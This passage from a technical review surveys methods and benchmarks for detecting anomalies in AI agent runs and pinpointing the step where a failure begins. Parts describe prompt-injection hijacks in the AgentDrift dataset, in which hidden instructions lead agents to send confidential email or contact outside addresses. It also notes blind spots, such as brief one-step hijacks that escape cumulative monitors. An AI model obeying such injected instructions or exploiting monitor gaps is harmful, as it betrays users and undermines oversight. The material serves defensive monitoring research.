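The calculation assumes that warning signs are independent from step to step and occur at known frequencies. Neither assumption is likely to hold for agents, but one can still add up a detector's scores in a similar way and choose the threshold by replaying normal runs. A harder problem is that CUSUM works best when an anomaly persists. If an agent sends one confidential email and then returns to its task, the total may rise by a point and fall again without reaching the threshold. A detector for agents therefore probably also needs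 a rule that raises an alarm immediately on certain serious actions.

### A guaranteed limit over the whole run

A sequential test can limit the chance of any false alarm in a run, however long the run is. One version uses the same evidence as CUSUM but lets the total go below zero. Exponentiating the total gives a likelihood ratio, which starts at 1 and, in a normal run, has an expected value of 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/a in a normal run is at most a. A detector that fires only when the ratio reaches 100 therefore has a false-alarm rate of at most 1% per run.

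With the warning signs above, a threshold of 3 points corresponds to a ratio of 4³, or 64. At most 1 in 64 normal runs (1.6%) would ever have a false alarm. CUSUM with the same threshold raises a false alarm in 30% of normal 50-step runs.

The drawback is a longer delay when the anomaly begins late. The total falls by an average of 5.4 points over nine normal steps, so after an onset at step 10 the test needs about 14 anomalous steps to reach 3 points, while CUSUM needs four or five. One compromise is to keep CUSUM and raise its threshold. A CUSUM alarm at k points requires that a test started at some earlier step has gained k points, and each such test has at most a 1/4^k chance of doing so in a normal run. The chance of a false alarm over 50 steps is therefore at most 50/4^k, which is 0.3% for a threshold of 7 points.

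The guarantee depends on knowing how often the evidence appears in normal runs. If an update makes the agent mention its doubts more often, this evidence will become more common and the limit will no longer hold. Using a language model's score of 0.9 also requires first estimating how common such scores are in normal and anomalous runs, because the score is not itself a likelihood ratio.

### What agent studies have tested

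Measuring delay requires runs with labels for individual steps. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides these for 12,536 synthetic runs involving prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A language model generated the runs under strict labelling rules, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Each step is labelled as benign, the entry point of an injection the agent later obeys, the entry point of an injection it resists, or a hijacked action.

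Their detector is a deliberately simple logistic regression on six features of the completed run, such as the number of steps, the number of suspicious keywords and whether the agent contacted an address outside the user's organisation and contacts. It had a precision of 0.778, a recall of 0.554 and an F1 of 0.647 on the test set.

| Type of run | Flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Full hijack: every step after the injection serves the attacker | 410 of 466 (88.0%) |
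| Partial hijack: the agent obeys for one or two steps, then recovers | 19 of 231 (8.2%) |
| Delayed execution: one hijacked step among normal ones | 31 of 134 (23.1%) |
| Failed attack: the agent resists | 42 of 225 (18.7%) |
| Hard negative: harmless content that looks suspicious | 26 of 225 (11.6%) |
| Benign | 63 of 600 (10.5%) |

The false-alarm rate is 12.5% over the three types of run without a successful attack. Because 44% of the test runs contain a successful attack, a detector that flagged every run would get an F1 of 0.61, and this detector's F1 is only slightly better. It also finds few of the attacks that hijack only one or two steps, which would be difficult to detect with CUSUM too.

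Pinjari and Saint-Germain didn't test the detector during runs, but we can work out what its false-alarm rate would be. All six features can only stay the same or increase as a run gets longer, and their published weights are all positive, so the score never falls. A detector that checked after every step would therefore flag exactly the same runs as one that checked only at the end. Its false-alarm rate per run would still be 12.5%, but its delay is unknown.

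The labels depend on whether the agent obeys an injection, which nobody can know when the injection arrives. A live detector that recognised every injection immediately could prevent every hijack in the dataset, but it would also flag all 1,500 failed attacks. The dataset's default scoring would count these as false alarms, giving the detector a precision of 79% and a false-alarm rate of 21%. The detector could avoid many of them by waiting for the agent's next proposed action and checking that action before it runs, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

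A detector could also do well on AgentDrift without noticing an attack. The injection enters at step 3 in 51% of successful attacks, so a detector that always raised an alarm at step 3 would be exactly on time in those runs, but it would also raise one in every benign run. In four of the five subject areas, looking up the names and addresses of the user and contacts in the training data identified successful attacks with 93–98% accuracy. A detector could therefore flag many of the right runs at step 1, before any injection. Whole-run scoring would count such an alarm as a hit, while first-alarm scoring would count it as a false alarm. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend replacing the names with placeholders or ensuring that no person appears in both the training and test sets.

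*StepShield* is a set of 9,429 coding-agent runs designed to study when to intervene. It marks the step where a rogue agent departs from its task and includes matching clean runs, so researchers can use it to measure both detection delay and false alarms. AgentDrift's runs have only 3 to 11 steps, so they are of little use for studying either over a long task.

Some results that appear to show live detection come from completed runs. Badave and colleagues found that a flag for whether the agent's reasoning was clear and justified predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.689 for their best trained classifier. They suggest using such flags to stop agents in real time, but the evaluation system produced the flags at the end of each run. The flags could be much less predictive halfway through a run, before the agent has explained its conclusion.

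The *TrajAD* detector is also meant to work live, halting a faulty run and rolling the agent back. But in the main paper, Liu and colleagues report results only on completed runs from TrajBench, and they do not test the rollback. Zhao and colleagues' test on the opening parts of command-line runs is closer to live use. In that test, the model missed most of the runs that could no longer be recovered.

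*TrajAD*'s performance could drop on partial runs. The detector wouldn't yet have the steps after an error, which provide more evidence of it in a completed run. It might also mistake an unfinished run for a failed one, since it learned from completed runs. Some inefficiencies aren't visible at their onset, because a detour looks like ordinary exploration until the agent returns to where it started.

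The rollback could add errors. A false alarm sends the agent back to repeat a sound step, and if the agent makes the same choice again, the detector may flag it again. Even a correct alarm helps only if the detector locates the faulty step accurately enough and the environment allows the agent to undo what it did. For example, the agent may easily restore an old address in a database, but it can't take back an email it has sent. Measuring the benefit would require running the same tasks with and without rollback and comparing completed tasks, damage and total steps, including steps repeated because of false alarms.

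## What counts as the onset step and how a predicted onset is scored

A rollback works only if the agent returns to a point before its mistake. But benchmarks define the onset of a mistake differently, so the same predicted step can be correct under one definition and wrong under another.

### Six definitions applied to one run

The simplest definition of the onset step, which Liu and colleagues use in *TrajAD*, is the first wrong step. In the invented address-change run, this is the guess at step 4, because searching by name at step 3 was a reasonable start.

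Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When dataset to study which step causes a failure. They define a decisive error with a thought experiment. Take a mistake at step t, replace it with the correct action, keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones accordingly. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was decisive. The onset is the earliest decisive error:

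t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ_t) = 0 }

Here τ is the original run, τ_t is the run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. In the invented run, t* is also 4, because a search for the email address at that point would have found account 2047. Correcting the write at step 6 would also make the run succeed, but step 6 comes later.

The two definitions give different answers when a run contains a harmless slip. If the agent had looked up the same rules twice at the start, *TrajAD* would count the repeat as an inefficiency and place the onset there, but the decisive error would still be the guess. The labelling guide for Who&When also tells annotators to choose an agent that made a mistake over one that only took redundant steps.

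The thought experiment is less precise than the formula suggests, because the result depends on how much the later steps may change. If we assume they all become correct, correcting even a harmless early slip turns the run into a success. It makes more sense to change the later steps only as the agent would have changed them after the correction, but then annotators have to predict those changes.

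Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, meaning that every feasible continuation of the run fails. An early mistake doesn't count if a later component is still supposed to catch it. In their example, one agent invents a fact at step t, and a verifier fails to catch it at step t + 2. They place the onset at t + 2, even though the first faulty step is t.

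In the invented run, the onset step depends on what counts as failure. If a program compares only the final database with the correct one, failure isn't inevitable until step 10. Even after the error message at step 9, the agent could restore the old address on account 2041, which it saw at step 4, and then update account 2047. If any write to another customer's account counts as failure, the onset is step 6.

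Chen and colleagues found that the onsets in two of their three systems were heavily concentrated in the early steps. Taken literally, this definition should put many onsets late, since an agent can often start again, so their annotators probably judged whether recovery was realistic rather than merely possible.

The labelling protocol for OpenClawBench has fields for three onsets:

- The earliest recoverable onset is the first step where a rollback or another intervention is plausible.
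- The earliest harmful onset is the first step of harmful behaviour.
- The earliest contamination onset is the first step where something wrong enters the stored state.

In the invented run, the recoverable onset is step 4 and the harmful onset is step 6. Contamination also begins at step 6 if the customer database counts as state, but the run has no contamination if only the agent's own memory counts. If the agent had saved a note at step 5 that Maria's account was 2041, contamination would have begun at that step, before any harm to a customer's record.

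| Definition | Onset in the invented run | Most useful for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First faulty step | 4 | Rollback |
| Decisive error | 4 | Blame |
| Failure becomes inevitable | 10, or 6 under a stricter check | Blame, when a later check should have caught the mistake |
| Earliest recoverable onset | 4 | Rollback |
| Earliest harmful onset | 6 | Incident review |
| Earliest contamination onset | 6, or none | Incident review |

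A rollback has to remove the mistake from the agent's reasoning as well as from the database. If the agent restarts just before step 6, its reasoning still identifies 2041 as the right account, and it will probably make the same write again. Restarting just before step 3 only requires it to repeat a search. An onset placed too early is therefore usually better for a rollback than one placed too late.

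A developer deciding which component to fix can start with the decisive error, but may also need to know which check failed. In the example from Chen and colleagues, the verifier needs fixing even though it didn't invent the fact. Step 6 is the more useful answer for an incident reviewer, who first needs to know when the damage began and which records to repair. The contamination onset also helps the reviewer find later steps that relied on bad information.

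The decisive error and the point of inevitable failure exist only in failed runs. If the guess had been right, neither definition would give an onset, even though the process would still be faulty. Both definitions would therefore be of little use for OpenClawBench, where almost every run passed its task check.

OpenClawBench's labelling guide and public dataset also define onset differently. The guide tells labellers to mark the earliest step where intervention could plausibly prevent the anomaly, but the dataset gives the earliest harmful step, which suits incident review better than rollback. A detector that followed the guide and answered step 4 for the invented run would be two steps away from the dataset's type of label.

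Who&When numbers steps from 0 and *TrajAD* numbers them from 1, so a detector that found every onset but used the wrong convention would never get an exact match.

### Scoring one prediction in five ways

Let t* be the labelled onset and t̂ the predicted one. If the labels include the whole faulty stretch of the run, let S* be the labelled span and Ŝ the predicted span.

- Exact match is 1 if t̂ = t*, and 0 otherwise.
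- Match within k steps is 1 if |t̂ − t*| ≤ k, and 0 otherwise.
- Step distance is |t̂ − t*|.
- Span overlap, or intersection over union, is |Ŝ ∩ S*| / |Ŝ ∪ S*|. It divides the number of steps in both spans by the number in at least one of them.
- Joint exact match, which *TrajAD* uses, is 1 if t̂ = t* and the detector's description of the error is similar enough to the reference description.

Suppose a detector places the onset in the invented run at step 5 and marks steps 5 to 7 as faulty. The table shows how this prediction scores against two reasonable labels.

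| Measure | Label: onset 4, span 4–6 | Label: onset 6, span 6–10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Match within one step | 1 | 1 |
| Step distance | 1 | 1 |
| Span overlap | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Joint exact match | 0 | 0 |

The predicted onset, step 5, is within one step of both labels, but it is the only one of the three steps where the agent makes no mistake. The agent is just checking that the new address exists. Rolling back to just before step 5 would leave the wrong guess in place, so a prediction can match within one step and still be useless for rollback.

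A related problem is that step distance treats early and late predictions alike. If the true onset is step 4, predictions of 3 and 5 are both off by one step, but only a prediction of 3 would let a rollback undo the guess. Evaluators can report early and late errors separately. They can also report the median distance, since a few badly misplaced onsets in very long runs can dominate the average.

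Span overlap is useful when a reviewer has to inspect every affected step. It needs a baseline too, because a detector that marked the whole run would score 0.30 against the first label and 0.50 against the second. The public release of OpenClawBench leaves out the spans, so outside researchers can't calculate overlap from its labels.

Liu and colleagues introduced joint exact match after early tests in which models got about 71.5% of step numbers right, often by guessing. They measure similarity with the Ratcliff–Obershelp algorithm, which compares characters rather than meanings. It finds the longest string that two texts share, then repeats the search in the text on either side of that string. The similarity is twice the number of matched characters divided by the combined length of the texts, and it must exceed 0.2.

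The similarity score can be too high or too low. If the reference description is "guessed the account", then "ignored the error", which names a different fault, scores 0.50, mainly because both phrases contain "ed the", while "chose 2041 blindly", which names the right fault, scores only 0.16. Phrases this short exaggerate the problem, but the score still reflects shared wording more than shared meaning. A person or a language model could compare the meanings instead, though either would make some mistakes.

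### Accuracy among which runs?

A detector can locate an anomaly only if it has flagged the run. Suppose a test set has 100 anomalous runs. A detector with a recall of 0.8 flags 80 of them, and identifies the correct onset step in 60% of those, or 48. Its conditional accuracy is 0.6 among the anomalies it detected, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 among all anomalies.

Conditional accuracy overstates the performance of a detector that misses the hard cases. If another detector flags only the 40 most obvious anomalies and finds the right step in 36 of them, its conditional accuracy is 0.9, but its overall accuracy is 0.36. Its conditional accuracy is much higher than the first detector's, even though it finds the right step in 12 fewer runs.

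Conditional accuracy still helps a developer see whether a detector is weak at noticing anomalies or at locating them. To compare two detectors fairly, one can calculate it on the anomalies that both flagged.

Neither figure includes false alarms. If the first detector also flags 80 normal runs, it raises 160 alarms, and only 48 of them (30%) give the right onset step for a real anomaly. This share matters if every alarm triggers a rollback.

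The standard task on Who&When is to locate the error in a run already known to have failed, so accuracy on it doesn't measure whether a detector can tell that a run failed. An operator who doesn't know which runs have failed will probably locate a smaller share of the errors.

We can partly infer the denominator of the joint exact match score in *TrajAD* from the reported results. The detector scores 53.75% on a test set in which half the runs are normal. If normal runs were in the denominator but never counted as matches, the score couldn't exceed 50%. If they counted as matches when correctly labeled "normal", the untrained models would have scored far above the 3% to 9% that Liu and colleagues report. The denominator must therefore contain only anomalous runs, but it could be all of them or only the detected ones. If it is only the detected ones, and the published recall of 82% is correct,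 the detector located about 44% of all anomalies.

### What guessing scores

A detector that picks one of a run's T steps at random has a 1/T chance of an exact match. With a tolerance of one step, most guesses cover three steps. If the onset is equally likely to be at any step, the chance of a match is then (3T − 2)/T². Always picking the middle step raises the chance slightly, to 3/T.

| Steps in the run | Random guess, exact | Random guess, within one step | Middle step, within one step |
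| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 33% | 78% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 52% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 6% | 6% |

A detector that places 70% of onsets within one step is only 10 percentage points better than a fixed guess on five-step runs, but 64 points better on 50-step runs. An average over runs of mixed length can hide this difference.

Real onsets cluster at certain points in a run, which can make a fixed guess even more successful. The cluster is at step 3 in AgentDrift, towards the middle of the run in TrajBench, and near the start in two of the systems that Chen and colleagues studied. A good baseline finds the most common onset in the training set, as a step number or a fraction of the run's length, and predicts it for every test run.

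Zhang and colleagues used tolerances only for the runs from a hand-built system, which have up to 130 steps. They left out their other runs, which have at most 10 steps, because a tolerance would have inflated the scores. Even on the longer runs, the method that came last with a tolerance of one step came first with a tolerance of two.

Zhang and colleagues' random baseline for exact matches is 4.16% on the hand-built system's runs and 19.06% on the short ones. The second figure is surprisingly high. The short runs have 5 to 10 steps, and Chen and colleagues put the average at 9.6 model calls, so a uniform random guess should be right only about 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues may have drawn their guesses or counted steps differently. One method they tested, which gives a language model the whole run at once, scored 12.5% to 13.5%, which is worse than the published baseline but slightly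 better than a uniform guess.

### How often people agree on the onset

Exact match is a fair test only if the label is reliable to a single step. In the 140-run audit of OpenClawBench, Liu and colleagues compared the automatic onsets with human ones and found that they were within one step of each other in 97 of 103 runs (94.2%).

The labelling model flagged those 103 runs and people also judged them anomalous. The model had flagged 115 runs in total, so people agreed that there was an anomaly, and roughly where it began, in 84% of them. As with detectors, leaving out the runs where the verdict itself was wrong makes the result look better.

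The human onset was Annotator A's answer unless adjudication had replaced it. If Annotator B's answers are used instead, the agreement is 96 of 103 runs. The result changes in one run, where A chose step 2, B chose step 1 and the model chose step 3. The annotators seldom disagreed about the onset. Four of their 42 adjudicated disputes were about it, and their answers were one step apart in four other runs.

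Onsets matched in all 37 runs for the two anomaly types that centre on a write, and in 60 of 66 runs for the other three types. A write may be easier to locate because it is a distinct action, whereas an agent can become overconfident gradually. But with only six mismatches in total, the difference could be due to chance.

Two labellers choosing steps at random would agree within one step 52% of the time in five-step runs and 28% of the time in ten-step runs, so 94% agreement is a good result. But the one-step tolerance can hide real disagreements. If an agent makes an unsupported guess at one step and acts on it at the next, a labeller who marks the guess and one who marks the action are counted as agreeing.

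Gold-300 has no onset labels, and the public files for the other 140 audited runs give only the human verdicts and anomaly types. Outside researchers must therefore use the automatic labels to test a detector's predicted onsets on OpenClawBench.

Agreeing on the onset seems harder in failures of multi-agent systems. Chen and colleagues had experts label their runs independently before discussing the uncertain cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement much as Cohen's kappa does, was 0.72 for the responsible component and 0.64 for the step. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers, even though they spent about 84 hours on 184 runs, or 27 minutes per run. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, so each run has one label, but users can't tell whether that label was obvious or narrowly decided.

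Missing information may explain some of their uncertainty. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its runs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause from these records. They had a reason to look for this weakness because they were introducing a competing dataset, but the problem is real. If an agent gives a wrong date, a developer needs to see its input to tell whether it misread its source or received the wrong date from another agent.

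### Can a run have several onsets?

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have more than one defensible onset. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web before writing any code, and so considers starting with code a failure. Another analyst thinks starting with code is acceptable and attributes the failure to a different step. Both analysts have a reasonable view of how to do the task.

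To build the benchmark MP-Bench, In and colleagues had three experts independently read 289 runs and decide whether each step helped cause the failure. The experts explained each fault they marked and described what the agent should have done instead. They disagreed about the failure steps in up to about 60% of cases. MP-Bench ranks the steps by the share of experts who marked them, and doesn't choose a single answer.

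If three experts read the invented run, all of them might mark step 4, two might mark step 6 and one might mark step 10. Ranked by the share of experts who marked them, the steps would be step 4 (100%), step 6 (67%) and step 10 (33%). An evaluator could then give partial credit to a detector that named step 6, which would get none if it had to match a single label of step 4 exactly.

In and colleagues also argue that language models have scored poorly at locating failures largely because earlier benchmarks rejected reasonable answers. That is plausible, but accepting more answers also raises the score of a detector that guesses at random. If 3 of 10 steps count as correct, one random guess is right 30% of the time, and three different guesses include a correct one 71% of the time. In and colleagues sampled the models several times, so a fair comparison has to give a random detector the same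 number of guesses.

The 60% figure may also overstate how often experts' explanations are incompatible. The experts could mark several steps in a run, so two could agree on the main mistake and differ only because one also marked a minor slip. They also received no guidance on which strategies to consider correct, because the aim was to collect different views. This probably produced more disagreement than a detailed guide would have.

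The main practical objection is that a rollback needs a single step to return to, which is why *TrajAD* uses one onset. If several onsets are defensible, the earliest is usually the safest, because returning to just before step 4 also undoes the write at step 6. However, a rollback to an earlier step repeats more work, and the amount can be large if one expert objects to the whole strategy at step 1 and the others object to a detail at step 40. A reasonable compromise is to roll back to the earliest step that most experts would mark and give developers the full ranking.

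A narrower definition can also prevent some disagreements. If the onset is defined as the first write to a wrong account, everyone who reads the invented run should choose step 6, whatever they think of the earlier guess. The high agreement in the OpenClawBench audit fits this idea, since its onset is the first harmful step. Chen and colleagues also define the onset formally, but their experts still disagreed fairly often, perhaps because deciding when failure became inevitable requires judging what the agents could still have done.

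## How accurately detectors locate the onset

Detectors are much worse at locating the onset than at recognising an anomalous run. On natural failures, published exact-match scores range from about 3% to 43%. Scores on planted errors are higher, but some of the difference may come from how the builders made the runs.

### *TrajAD* and planted errors

Liu and colleagues' *TrajAD* detector scores 53.75% on TrajBench for joint exact match, which requires both the step and the description of the error to match. Its base model, Qwen3-4B, scored 5.54% before training, and the best untrained model, Gemma-3-4B, scored 9.07%.

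Part of this gain may come from wording rather than better location, because training taught the detector to write descriptions like the reference ones. The main paper doesn't report each model's accuracy on the step number alone, which would separate the two effects.

The early scores of about 71.5% on step numbers alone are also puzzling. Liu and colleagues attribute them to guessing, but a blind guess in a ten-step run is right only 10% of the time, so the model must have had some clue. The clue may have come from planting the error, which can leave traces such as a switch to another model's writing. Requiring a description doesn't remove that clue, because a detector could notice the switch first and then describe whatever looks wrong at that step.

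Locating the onset also transferred less well to new environments than detecting anomalous runs. When Liu and colleagues left simulated physical environments out of the training data, joint exact match on those runs was 38.25%, compared with 52.54% with them included and 11.48% for the untrained model. The macro-F1 for whole runs hardly changed. A detector can flag an anomalous run from evidence at any step, but to locate the onset in an unfamiliar environment, it has to identify which action first went wrong. The descriptions may also be worded differently for these runs, so the true drop in step accuracy could be smaller than 14 points.

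The choice of training runs also affected the results. Training on 50,000 of the roughly 60,000 available runs gave a joint exact match of 61.02%, about seven points higher than training on all of them.

### Three ways to search a failed run

Who&When contains natural failures: 126 short runs by automatically assembled teams of agents, and 58 mostly longer ones by Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Zhang and colleagues tested three search procedures on them, mainly with GPT-4o:

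- All at once: the model reads the whole run and names the step with the decisive error.
- Step by step: the model reads one step at a time and decides whether it contains a mistake. The search ends at the first "yes".
- Binary search: the model reads the whole run and decides which half contains the mistake. It then reads only that half, and repeats the process until one step is left.

The step-by-step model stops too early if it flags a sound step. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has only a 38% chance of reaching an onset at step 20 (0.95^19) and less than a 1% chance of reaching one at step 100. Binary search needs only seven decisions for a 128-step run, but one wrong decision permanently excludes the onset. If each decision is right 80% of the time, the search succeeds in 21% of such runs. In the invented address-change run, the error message at step 9 could easily lead the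 model to choose the second half, although the wrong guess is at step 4.

Reading everything at once avoids these accumulated errors, but the model has to pick out one step from a long text. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why this method was the worst at finding the exact step.

| Procedure, with GPT-4o | Short runs, correct answer given | Short runs, no answer | Hand-built system, correct answer given | Hand-built system, no answer |
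| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 12.50% | 13.53% | 5.26% | 3.51% |
| Step by step | 25.51% | 15.31% | 7.02% | 8.77% |
| Binary search | 23.98% | 16.59% | 6.90% | 6.90% |

"Correct answer" here means the answer to the task the agents were working on, not the location of the error. On the hand-built system's runs, each procedure got between two and five runs right, which is too few to tell which procedure is best.

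The study's headline figure of 14.2% is the unweighted average of the four step-by-step scores, so the 58 hand-built runs together count as much as the 126 short ones. Weighting every run equally would raise the figure to about 16.5%.

Reading the whole run at once is still useful for finding the right part of it. On the hand-built system's runs, this method named a step within five of the labelled one 43% of the time, compared with 34% for the step-by-step search. It also used the fewest tokens, about 17,000 per run, while the step-by-step search used 88,000 because it kept rereading earlier steps.

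Zhang and colleagues also combined the two methods. The model first read the whole run to name the responsible agent, then checked only that agent's steps one by one. This raised exact accuracy on the hand-built runs from 7.9% to 12.3% and used 149,000 tokens.

### Later methods on the same runs

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, took an idea from software testing, where a line of code that runs mostly in failing tests is a likely bug. Their method, FAMAS, reruns the failed task 20 times. A language model turns each log into a list of actions and their results, and groups those that mean the same thing. FAMAS then scores each action with a formula based on

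½ × (a / (a + b) + a / (a + c))

where a is the number of failed runs that contain the action, b is the number of failed runs without it, and c is the number of successful runs that contain it.

Suppose 21 attempts at the address change produce 11 failures and 10 successes. If the agent guesses account 2041 in every failed run and in no successful one, the guess scores 1. The agent looks up the rules in all 21 runs, so that action scores 0.76. But the error message at step 9 also appears only in the failed runs, and in all of them, so sending the confirmation scores 1 too. The formula gives high scores to whatever occurs mostly in failed runs, including the consequences of the mistake. FAMAS multiplies this score by weights for how often an action recurs and how typical it is of its agent, but the weights don't depend on which action came first.

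FAMAS found the decisive action in 54 of the 184 runs (29.35%), which isn't quite the same as finding the decisive step. If an agent makes the same bad search at steps 3 and 21, FAMAS treats both as one action, so it apparently doesn't have to identify which step was decisive. That may help explain why it did better on the hand-built system's runs (41.4%), where agents often retry, than on the short ones (23.8%).

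It also requires knowing which reruns succeeded, and it takes an average of 105 minutes per failure. A support team would need a copy of its customer database and email system to rerun an address change 20 times. If the agent failed every time, the team would have no successful runs to compare.

In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a much faster method. A language model converts each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a small neural network scores every step. The step with the highest score is the predicted onset. They trained the network on about 4,200 synthetic failures, which a language model wrote by giving failed runs a new course and a new error. StepFinder located 29.6% of onsets in the short runs, at 0.6 seconds per run, and 23.0% in the hand-built system's runs, at 3.6 seconds per run.

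These figures may be somewhat optimistic. Zhu and colleagues tuned StepFinder's settings separately for the two groups and describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have used test results to choose the settings. The settings affected the results on the hand-built runs, where versions tuned for different measures scored from 16.7% to 23.0%.

A reviewer could also check StepFinder's top three steps, which included the onset in 60% of the short runs and 30% of the hand-built ones. The short-run result partly reflects chance, since three random picks would include the onset 30% of the time in a ten-step run and 60% in a five-step run.

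Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) also trained a small network in *ASCon*, but gave it more information about which agent took each step and how that agent had behaved elsewhere in the run. They trained and tested it on TracerTraj, a collection of failed runs in coding, mathematics and general tasks, some with injected faults. ASCon located 63.3% of onsets in the 790 test runs, compared with 52.7% for a StepFinder model trained on the same data. A separate comparison in the same paper reports 66.2% for ASCon. The difference between the two ASCon results, 23 runs, is larger than the effect of some components the comparison was meant to measure.

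On Who&When, without further training, ASCon's accuracy fell to 20.1%. It found 37 onsets and StepFinder found 35, so ASCon's lead had almost disappeared.

ASCon was more useful as a source of hints. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model that read each whole run at once, found 41 onsets on its own. When Jiang and colleagues added ASCon's step scores to the prompt, it found 80. Even if ASCon and the language model had each been right on completely different runs when used separately, they would have found only 78 in total. The language model must therefore have used more than ASCon's top choice, perhaps by picking out the real mistake from several high-scoring steps.

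The table compares accuracy on Who&When. The totals for StepFinder and AgenTracer, a language model trained to trace failures, are calculated from the scores Zhu and colleagues list for the two groups.

| Method | What it uses besides the log | Short runs | Hand-built system | All 184 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | Nothing | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13.3% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o | Correct answer | 25.5% | 7.0% | 19.7% |
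| FAMAS | 20 reruns and their outcomes | 23.8% | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| StepFinder | Training on synthetic failures | 29.6% | 23.0% | 27.5% |
| AgenTracer | Training on other failed runs | 37.3% | 20.7% | 32.1% |
| ASCon | Training on TracerTraj | – | – | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all at once | Nothing | – | – | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with hints | ASCon's scores | – | – | 43.5% |

Scores have clearly improved since the first GPT-4o results, but the ranking of the newer methods is uncertain. With 184 runs, a score of 30% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 23% to 37%.

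Differences in set-up may matter as much. Zhu and colleagues reran the step-by-step search with GPT-4o and the correct answer, and got 20.1% on the short runs instead of 25.5%. Jiang and colleagues measured 26.6% for AgenTracer on the full set, while the scores in the table work out to 32.1%.

The judge model has also improved. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods, including the three original procedures, on Who&When with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All five scored between 30.4% and 36.4%, so a newer model with an old procedure can match most of the specialised methods in the table. But these scores are at least eight points above the score Jiang and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the all-at-once procedure, even though V4-Pro is usually the stronger model. That gap is almost as large as FAMAS's advantage over the best GPT-4o procedure.

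### Runs of 150 steps

The runs in Who&When average 22 steps. LongRCA Bench is mainly for testing much longer runs. It contains 1,140 natural failures from five benchmarks, including coding, travel planning and web tasks, and these runs average 156 steps. The onset is the earliest step that introduces a decisive error still unrepaired when the run ends. In half of the runs, at least 48 steps follow the onset.

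Zhang and colleagues also introduced a method, RCTA, in which a language model summarises the run in segments and uses the summaries to pick out suspicious steps. The program then retrieves the original text of those steps, along with any earlier instructions one agent gave another. Finally, the model compares the instructions with what the agents did, to decide whether an agent made a new mistake or faithfully carried out a bad instruction.

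RCTA was compared with the three original procedures and two newer methods, ECHO and FALAT. ECHO has several simulated analysts vote on the answer, and FALAT traces which steps depend on which. All six methods used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Exact step | Within five steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 16.9% |
| Binary search | 3.4% | 13.3% |
| ECHO | 13.2% | 24.7% |
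| FALAT | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 37.4% |

All of these are better than random guessing, which would find the exact step less than 1% of the time in a run of median length (145 steps). RCTA did best on all five sources, but its accuracy ranged from 18.8% on travel planning to 38.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Travel planning makes up 60% of the runs, which lowers the average. If each source counted equally, RCTA would score 28.3%.

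People found these runs difficult too. Twenty-two computer science students labelled them, and more than one student labelled 294 of the runs. Pairs of students chose the same step in 40.3% of comparisons and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. If their errors were independent, each student would have matched the correct step at most about 63% of the time, since 0.63² is about 0.40. Expert review should have made the final labels more reliable than that. But 63% is a more realistic estimate than 100% of what one careful person could achieve, and RCTA is well below that.

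Switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI helped the simple procedure more than it helped RCTA. On a fixed sample of 200 runs, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 17.0% for reading everything at once and from 27.0% to 30.0% for RCTA. Choosing the evidence carefully seems to matter more here than the choice between these two models. It isn't clear which part of RCTA is responsible, because removing any one component lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6 points on this sample, but none of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

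Longer runs probably make the onset harder to locate, but the evidence is mixed. With the same model, the five existing methods scored over 30% on Who&When and at most 13.2% on LongRCA Bench, which has longer runs but also different tasks and agents. Within LongRCA Bench, all six methods did best on the shortest runs, but accuracy didn't keep falling as runs got longer. RCTA scored 18.6% on the second-longest group and 23.6% on the longest, where most runs had 221 to 400 steps. The number of steps after the onset had no consistent effect on accuracy either.

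In the earlier Who&When result, all three procedures fell to nearly 0% accuracy on runs of 93 to 130 steps. But the 58 runs were split into five groups, so each group has only about a dozen runs if the groups are similar in size. A method with a true accuracy of 5% would miss the onset in all of a dozen runs more than half of the time.

### Mistaking a symptom for the cause

A mistake often looks harmless when the agent makes it, though its consequences can be obvious later. Ge and colleagues describe a run in which an agent searched the web with a badly worded query at step 3, got the wrong results, and repeated the mistake at step 21. A language model incorrectly identified a file-reading action between those steps as the source of the failure. The log for that action contained the words "Error" and "file not found".

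An agent can also fix a later problem but leave the cause of the failure in place. In a travel-planning run from LongRCA Bench, an agent recorded the one-night lodging price as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected a mistake in the food and activity budget, but the lodging price stayed wrong. A detector that looked for the last obvious problem would choose the budget error, which the agents had already fixed.

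Zhu and colleagues found that networks like theirs tend to pick late steps as the onset, so StepFinder subtracts a penalty that grows from zero at the first step to its maximum at the last. Without the penalty, accuracy falls from 29.6% to 27.0% on the short runs and from 23.0% to 20.1% on the hand-built ones.

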